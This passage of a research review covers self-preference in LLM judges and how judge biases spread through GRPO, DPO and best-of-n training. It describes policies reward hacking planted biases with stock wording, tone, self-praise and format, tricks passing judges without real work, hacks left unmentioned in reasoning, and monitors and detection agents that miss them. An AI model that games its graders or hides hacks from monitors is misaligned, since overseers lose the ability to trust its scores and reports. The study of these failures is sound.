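Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had a β near zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, so its β was +0.31. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a β of −0.23.

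A judge that is good at recognizing quality can still favor its own answers or those of other models, so a developer can't assume that a capable judge is impartial. The researchers gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better, and 13 of the 20 models chose the better answer at least 80 times. Of these 13, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four favored other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three stayed within that range. The paper calls the six "Machiavellian Judges", but the experiment didn't test for strategy or intent. The paper also suggests that stronger models are often more biased, although its comparison found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference.

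There are two reasons to be cautious about the individual scores. The first is that the baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. By their definition, each pair from two other models counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever kind of answer it prefers. This corrects for judges that change their verdicts with the order, but not for a preference for length. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will get a positive β even if authorship has no effect on its verdicts.

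The second reason is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers to determine which were of "equal quality". Their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin that defined a tie. When three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult selection of answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automated ones on about 80% of pairs. Some of the "equal" pairs probably contained a better answer, which a good judge would have been right to choose.

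A useful further test would be to have other judges evaluate LongCat's pairs. If they chose LongCat's answers nearly as often as LongCat did, the answers would be popular or underrated, and there would be little self-preference to explain.

### Removing the text and adding a label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) avoided differences in writing style by giving the judges no model-written text. The experiment started with 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements that would work well together. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale, without knowing which model had made each one.

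Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so those selections may just have been good. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that had given nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

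Dropping judges after seeing their scores could produce a convenient result, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the size of the effect vary by judge. They found no significant self-preference on average, but a lot of variation between judges. The average may therefore be near zero because some judges favour themselves and others do the reverse, as in the study by Yang and colleagues.

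The blind result may also not apply to ordinary answers, which contain much more of a model's style. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, so the selections carried some traces of the model. Chae and colleagues think these traces may have been too weak for the judges to notice. A judge that showed no self-preference here might still recognise and favour its own prose.

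In the second experiment, the researchers told the judges that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". For each judge, they used 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored similarly in the blind test. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, and every selection appeared under both labels. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while their real source changed scores by only 0.02 points.

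All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by more under the "other" label.

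An author's reputation can't explain this result, because the labels named no model. It could have influenced judges in the filename experiment described earlier, where the labels named particular kinds of author. A smaller test with research proposals found a less uniform effect. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

Developers can often leave authors' names out of what a judge reads. This is harder when a model reviews its own work mid-task, because the conversation shows that the model wrote the earlier answer.

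### When a developer's model grades its own family

AI developers usually publish a new model's test results in an accompanying report called a system card. If one of the developer's own models did the grading, readers may suspect that it favoured the new model. A broader criticism is that the two models may share assumptions, since they may have learned from similar data and the same company's idea of a good answer. The judge could then approve of the new model's answers without recognising their source, and hiding which model wrote them wouldn't help.

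*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on a task where such assumptions could matter. It tests how chatbots respond to 500 prompts involving risks to children. Some prompts come from a fictional child who is becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and companies may reasonably disagree about how warm the reply should be. The three models on the judging panel, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested.

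The judges' overall failure rates for each model showed no strong self-preference. But the researchers also analyzed 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. In that analysis, the odds of a judge calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower if the answer came from the judge's own model family. For example, a judge that would otherwise reject 30% of a model's answers would reject about 23% if the model belonged to its family.

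This leniency had little effect on the ranking because the differences between models were large. The panel rejected 7% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 58% of GPT-5.4's. Opus 4.6's failure rate was still low, and GPT-5.4's still high, when the researchers removed Opus 4.6 from the panel. This check matters because Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight in the panel's score, enough to cast doubt on the original result. The same leniency could have decided the order of two models that failed on 27% and 30% of prompts.

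On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, self-preference could matter between close competitors. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five large models. After adjustment for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points above the majority on a 100-point scale. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a rival company, also scored GPT-5's answers 1.9 points above the majority, so the majority may have underrated them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored them 2.0 points below the majority, the opposite of what family bias would predict.

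Google's Gemma models are a similar case. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, scored itself 10.9 points too high. The two larger Gemma models scored it 3.1 and 4.4 points too high, but two of the unrelated Qwen models overscored it by similar amounts, 4.1 and 4.9 points. The evidence for self-preference is therefore much stronger here than the evidence for family preference.

The choice of scale can also create an apparent family preference. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined a benchmark in which AI agents write research papers and a judge checks whether the papers describe the work honestly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. The table shows the average share of integrity checks the papers failed.

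| Maker of the agent | Papers | Original judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 | −63% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 | −51% |
| Open-weight models' makers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 | −14% |

Claude was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents when measured in percentage points. But the OpenAI agents' failure rate could have fallen by at most 3.5 points, and it fell by a larger proportion than the Anthropic agents' rate did. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so even a clear difference might not have come from the judge's model family.

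The original judge ran in OpenAI's Codex software and gave OpenAI's agents the best results, which might also raise the suspicion that it favoured its own model family. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on a language model's opinion, from a program that tried to trace the numbers in 99 papers to the agents' result files. It succeeded for 76% and 63% of the numbers from the two OpenAI agents, and for between 8% and 17% of those from each of the other seven. The OpenAI agents' good results therefore probably reflect a real difference.

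No such program exists for deciding whether a reply to a lonely child is too warm. If an Anthropic judge accepts an answer from Claude and a Google judge rejects it, their disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used parents' and clinicians' verdicts as their standard, and their panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. Without such a standard, a self-preference test can show that judges from different families disagree, but it can't detect an error they all make.

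Self-preference can put rival models in the wrong order in an audit. In GRPO training, one policy writes all the answers in a group, so a bonus for the judge's own family cancels out. Mistakes that the judge can't recognise are a bigger danger there, because some answers contain them and others don't. The part of measured self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to poor judgment can therefore still harm training, even though it isn't favouritism.

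## How a biased score changes a model's weights

GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a bias depends on which answers benefit from it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train a mathematics model, and *ReMaRL* (2026) uses the same basic calculation.

### From score to update

The training program turns each score in a group of answers into an advantage:

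advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are, and dividing by it puts scores from different prompts on a common scale. An answer has a positive advantage if it scores above the group's average and a negative advantage if it scores below.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the central step of training as

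change in weights = learning rate × average of (advantage × g)

where g is the gradient of the answer's log probability, the direction in which a small change in the weights would raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction, which makes the answer more likely. A negative advantage moves them the opposite way. An advantage of 1.34 pushes three times as hard as one of 0.45.

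Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer contains a clear explanation, some headings and a factual error, a high score makes all three more likely. Training separates the error from the other two only over many comparisons, as answers with the error score worse than answers without it.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, which slows the effect of a bias but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. But the next batch starts from the new probability, so ten such rises would make the token about six times as likely.

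### A bonus for headings

Suppose the policy writes four answers with true quality 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the two worst have headings. The judge gives each answer a score equal to its true quality, plus 0.5 if it has headings.

| Answer | Headings | True quality | Advantage without the bias | Judge's score | Advantage with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
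| B | No | 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.7 | −1.34 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | −0.45 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| D | Yes | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.8 | −0.45 |

Without the bias, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so answer A has an advantage of 0.3 / 0.224 = 1.34. With the bias, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.112. Training now reinforces C the most and suppresses B the most, although B is better than C.

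(The table uses the population standard deviation, as *PearlVLA* (2026) does. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention affects the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four when calculating the variance would make all the advantages here 13% smaller, but it wouldn't change their signs or order.)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training makes a feature such as headings more common if answers with it get a higher average reward than answers without it. The paper is about sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, but the result applies to any behavior. In our example, answers with headings average 0.9 and the others average 0.8, so headings become more common.

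The size of the bonus determines whether quality suffers too. If a policy writes only these four answers, each a quarter of the time, a bonus below 0.4 makes headings rarer despite the bias, because the answers that use them are so much worse. Between 0.4 and 0.5, headings and average quality both rise at first. At 0.5, quality stays level, because the harm of reinforcing C and suppressing B cancels the benefit of reinforcing A and suppressing D. Above 0.5, quality falls. A developer could therefore see real improvement early in training while the policy also picks up a habit that the judge overrates.

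### When leniency cancels out

Now suppose the judge adds 0.5 to all four scores. They become 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the mean also rises by 0.5. Each score is as far from the mean as it was without the bonus, so the advantages return to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The same is true if the judge is generous about every answer to a medical question but strict about every answer to a legal one, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the advantages either, because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double.

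This only works if the judge's scale has room for the higher scores. If the scale stops at 1, the lenient judge gives the four answers 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. The first three then have the same advantage, so training no longer favors A over C. If all four answers get the top score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A bias that favors only some answers can matter even if it is tiny. Suppose four answers all deserve a score of 0.6, and the judge adds 0.01 to the only one with headings. The answer with headings gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. Since the answers are equally good, the bias alone determines what training reinforces. A bonus of 0.5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

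The training method can have its own bias, separate from the judge's. In the original version of GRPO, the program divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty that each token gets in an equally bad 100-token answer. *OR Else* describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that corrects a bias toward longer responses. So if a policy's answers get longer during training, the cause may be the training method rather than the judge.

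### Random errors

Chance could also produce the scores of 0.9, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.8, and the update from that group would be just as wrong as with the heading bonus. But chance errors mostly cancel over thousands of groups, while errors from the heading bonus don't.

Noise still slows learning. It spreads out the scores, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks the part of each advantage that comes from quality. Rad and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for a judge that marks answers only as right or wrong. Let J be the share of right answers it accepts minus its false-accept rate. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then

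rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and noise affects mainly how long this takes. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. To test this, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

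*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also finds that the policy keeps improving under random errors, but that it ends up at a worse final level. One possible reason for the disagreement with Rad and colleagues is that their main analysis leaves out any penalty for moving away from the starting model, so even a weak signal eventually outweighs the errors.

The reassuring result also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, every wrong answer with headings, and no other wrong answers. If 30% of wrong answers have headings, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. But a wrong answer with headings always gets the reward, while a right answer gets it only 80% of the time, so training can favor wrong answers with headings even though J is positive.

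### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This does not change the weights unless the developer then trains the model on the selected answers. In our example, the biased judge would select C instead of A. Adding the same bonus to all four answers would again not change the selection.

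Because only the top-scoring answer is selected, a feature can spread even when it lowers the average score. Suppose half of a policy's answers have headings. The judge gives a 10 to one in ten of these, a 3 to the rest, and a 6 to every answer without headings. Answers with headings average 3.7. If the policy writes two answers and the judge picks the higher-scoring one, headings appear in 30% of selected answers, down from 50%. The share rises to 56% with 16 answers to choose from and 96% with 64, because a set of 64 nearly always includes a 10.

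Shapira and colleagues prove that both best-of-n and reinforcement learning can behave this way. As the pressure to score well increases, the highest scores matter more and the averages matter less. A judge that appears to discourage a feature in a test with light pressure may therefore encourage it under heavier pressure.

### Training on preference pairs

Developers can also turn a judge's verdicts into pairs of chosen and rejected answers, often by pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. In our example, the biased judge would choose C and reject B, so the pair would favor the worse answer. The pair doesn't record why C won, or whether it won by 0.3 or by 0.01.

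Developers train on such pairs in two main ways. They can use the pairs to build a reward model, or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy itself to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how many biased pairs it takes to bias a reward model. They started with pairs in which neither answer used the format they were studying, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that format, with the formatted version always marked as better. They then showed each reward model 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version, with separate runs for bold type and lists.

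| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold type | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full set had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. A few hundred careless or unusual verdicts could therefore have a large effect if they all favor the same format. The other pairs may not correct the bias, because that format may not appear in them.

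The researchers then trained policies with a reward model biased toward bold type and lists. The starting model used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. DPO on a fixed set of answers raised these figures to 4% and 45%. The increases were larger when the reward model kept scoring new answers as the policy changed. Repeated rounds of DPO reached 27% and 56%, while PPO, the older reinforcement learning method on which GRPO is based, reached 23% and 47%. Both versions of DPO used the same number of scored answers, so extra scoring can't explain the difference between them.

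It is harder to tell how much of the increase came from the added pairs, because the paper's main comparison of repeated training doesn't include a run with the original reward model. A similar model from another project used bold type in 42% of its answers even though the researchers had not deliberately biased it, so ordinary preference data may already contain a strong bias toward formatting.

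Best-of-n selection had a smaller effect. The reward model biased toward both bold type and lists was used to select from up to 256 answers from a different starting model. This raised the share of selected answers with bold type from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists from 57% to 64%.

### When the judge has no bias toward the feature

If the two best answers in our example had been the ones with headings, even a perfect judge would have made headings more common. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this kind of coincidence to study it. They trained a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't.

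GPT-4.1 ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, and in 0.1%, only the rejected answer did. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36% and 1%.

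A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs developed a bias toward answers that mention "AI", scoring them higher than otherwise similar answers 77% of the time. It had turned an accidental link between the word and quality into a preference for the word itself. PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, including answers to prompts without the phrase "can you". Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%.

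Two different effects contributed to these increases, and the researchers tested them separately:

- **Good answers that contain the word:** The researchers used four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection still made the word more common, because the better answers contained it.
- **A biased reward model:** The researchers took two other models whose answers had no link between the word and quality, and trained them with a reward model that favored the word. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10% to 21% for one and from 11% to 15% for the other, measured when each policy's answers were at their best.

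The second test suggests that much of the rise to 100% depended on the link in the original policy's answers, though the comparison is inexact because the tests used different models. The link didn't have to be strong. Choosing the best of 16 raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when they were no better.

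"Alignment tampering" doesn't require a model to intend to influence its training, or even to be aware of being trained, though the term suggests intent. Hahm and colleagues' experiments show that an unbiased judge isn't enough to prevent a feature from spreading. They leave open whether links like this arise in ordinary training and how often features spread this way in practice.

### How far training can go before quality falls

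Well before prompted language models became common judges, researchers had studied how training against an imperfect judge can go wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the score of a large reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a policy against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

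They described this with formulas based on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model)

over the answers that the trained policy writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward was approximately

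best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term represents the early gains, and β determines how quickly they disappear. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its largest gain of 1 at d = 2, and by d = 4 the whole gain is gone. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

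The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was slower.

Random noise of the usual bell-curve kind can't explain the decline. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is

gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

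When quality and random error in the score have equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real and half is luck. This error alone never makes quality fall as the score rises, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of the lengths it had seen.

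The exact constants are weak evidence about today's judges, since the experiments used GPT-3 models and treated a reward model as the standard of quality. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fit those methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

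### What a KL penalty does

If quality falls when a policy moves too far, an obvious response is to charge it for moving. A KL penalty changes the goal of training from the highest average reward to the highest value of

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues used 0.04. Shapira and colleagues give the exact solution for an ideal policy, one that training can adjust freely:

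new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

The formula includes the judge's score but not the reason for it. If two answers start out equally likely, doubling the probability of one incurs the same penalty whether that answer is excellent or merely has headings. To see the effect, we apply the formula to our four answers, each with a starting probability of 25%. Their average quality before training is 0.6.

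| Penalty strength (λ) | Average quality, accurate judge | Average quality, biased judge | Answers with headings, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strong) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 73% |
| 0.02 (weak) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 99% |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage from the biased judge, but also most of the improvement from the accurate judge. A developer who doesn't know which kind of judge they have can't determine the right strength from the penalty alone.

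Gao and colleagues similarly found that, for a given distance from the starting model, the true reward was about the same with or without a penalty, so adding one was like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings. Some developers now leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues did so because it hadn't improved their results, and *AgentMath* (2025) did so to let the policy explore more.

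A KL penalty is more useful against behavior that the starting model almost never shows. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, λ is 0.1, and one answer in a million contains a strange phrase that always earns a perfect score. Even if every other answer scored 0, the penalty would keep the phrase to about 2% of answers. In our example, headings were already in half of the answers, and they spread to 73% with the same penalty.

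## How a model finds and exploits a judge's bias

A policy can't benefit from a judge's bias until it writes an answer that the bias favors. Suppose it writes a group of eight answers to each prompt. If one answer in a thousand has the favored feature, fewer than 1% of groups contain it, so the bias affects hardly any updates. If one answer in ten has it, 57% of groups do. We therefore expect exploitation to start slowly and then speed up. Two studies from 2026 show how this happens in practice, one in which researchers deliberately planted biases in a judge and another in which a researcher came across the problem by accident.

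### Planting a known bias

Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. A "clean" judge grades each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy's reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

An answer with a clean score of 0.6 therefore gets 1.1 if it has the feature. Training uses only the total, but the researchers record both parts to see which one is growing.

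The policy was Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO on prompts from HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with explicit constraints. In each run, they rewarded one of four features: stock wording (such as "empower" or "feel free"), a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid three-part format.

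Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the clean score leveled off or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were so rare on those prompts that the policy didn't discover them in time. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't test it by training for longer.

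### When hacking begins

Training curves are noisy, so the researchers used a rule to decide when hacking began, which they call its onset. At each step they calculated two quantities:

- The average gap between the total reward and the clean score. Only the bonus separates the two scores, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned the bonus.
- The share of high-scoring answers (those with a total of at least 0.99) that had the feature.

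They smoothed the gap and the share over five steps and looked for the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the step that came up most often as the onset.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across the 12 combinations | Odds ratio |
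|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

This rule measures how far a feature has spread, not whether quality has fallen, so a run could pass the thresholds while its clean score was still rising. Answers with the feature also get into the high-scoring group more easily, because they need a clean score of only 0.49 while other answers need 0.99.

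### Features that accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy discovers a bias sooner if the favored feature tends to appear in good answers anyway. They measured this with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among other answers

An answer is "good" if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds are the share of answers with the feature divided by the share without it. For example, if 20% of good answers and 30% of the others praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. The researchers used only the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run.

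A ratio above 1 means that training for quality also spreads the feature, as it did with the word "AI" in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues. A ratio below 1 means that training for quality discourages the feature, which the bonus has to overcome. Self-praise had by far the lowest ratios and was the last feature to become established on both sets of prompts.

The ratio explains little about the other four runs. Wording on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but came third. Wording on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct had similar ratios, 0.91 and 0.86, but their onsets were 210 steps apart. The ratios are also imprecise. When the researchers repeated the HealthBench wording run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.87 instead of 0.91.

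### Features that are easy to write

The second proposed factor is how easily the policy can produce the feature, which should affect how fast hacking grows once it begins. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset. The exception was format on VerInstruct. To find out why, the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature. It succeeded in 100% of trials for wording, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

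The size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format feature spread. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the wording feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. But it reached 20% sooner with a larger bonus, at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0 and step 139 with a bonus of 0.3.

Only one of the four features was hard to write, and it led to hacking in only one setting, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested the question more broadly. It measured how often seven judges accepted 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematical work, and trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the trick that took over was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most readily. A measure called exposure was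 a better predictor. In six further runs, where two tricks each started at 3% to 3.8%, it correctly predicted which would take over. Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough to predict which of its weaknesses a policy will exploit.

The policy in that study used the tricks only on hard problems, where an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. The advantage differs because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In a group of four, a trick that is the only success gets an advantage of +1.73, but if three of the four succeed, each gets only +0.58.

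### What the planted biases cost

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on benchmarks close to their training tasks. For VerInstruct, they used IFBench, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions, so its results don't depend on a judge.

| Training | IFBench score, trained on VerInstruct | HealthBench score, trained on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
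| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for wording | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every model that hacked its reward did worse than the one trained on the clean score alone. On HealthBench, the bonuses for wording and tone mostly kept the policy from improving, and it still finished slightly above where it had started. Self-praise took hold last but did the most damage on both benchmarks, so a bias that is slow to appear isn't necessarily mild. Each setting was run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

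Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, would not have revealed the worst loss on IFBench. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits.

### How clean is the clean judge?

The clean judge doesn't add the planted bonus, but it may have its own biases. These don't affect the measured gap, because both totals include the clean score and it cancels out. But they could affect the finding that quality leveled off or fell during training, which depends on the clean judge.

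To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is fairly close, but the average doesn't show whether the judge tended to score higher or lower than the researchers. If it was slightly too generous to answers containing self-praise, for example, the clean score would understate the damage.

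The same divergence can appear without a planted bias. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

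The size of the gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may simply be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's own errors may instead have changed as the policy's style did, but they consider this less likely because the policy's answers had become more like templates.

### Finding the onset in a training log

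Developers don't normally have a clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analyzing a training log. It received the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but no information about the bonus. When it succeeded, it compared answers from across the run, guessed the shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it began to spread.

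The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers and the policy's reasoning at each of 16 steps.

| Detector | Onsets found (of 6) | Total error (steps) | Total distance outside the onset ranges (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 | 11 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 167 | 20 |
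| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Simple monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 3 | 300 | 255 |

The best version of the agent was off by an average of 20 steps, and most of its error came from the format run, where the feature spread gradually. It did better than Claude Code using the same model, which suggests that the search procedure helped.

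The simple monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. One reason may be that a closing such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in any single answer and is suspicious only when it appears across many. The policy's reasoning may not have helped the monitor much, since *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found that models often don't mention simple hacks in their reasoning.

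These results don't show that the agent could warn a developer in time, because it searched complete logs after training had ended and could compare early answers with fully developed hacking. The test also didn't measure false alarms, since it covered only the six runs with hacking and left out the two without. The agent sometimes found the right step but misidentified the cause. With Qwen3.5-397B, it located the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step, but described the shortcut as a format template.

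### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes unplanned reward hacking. Su was training models to recognize questions they couldn't answer, and ran 16 combinations of four base models and four mixes of training tasks. In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

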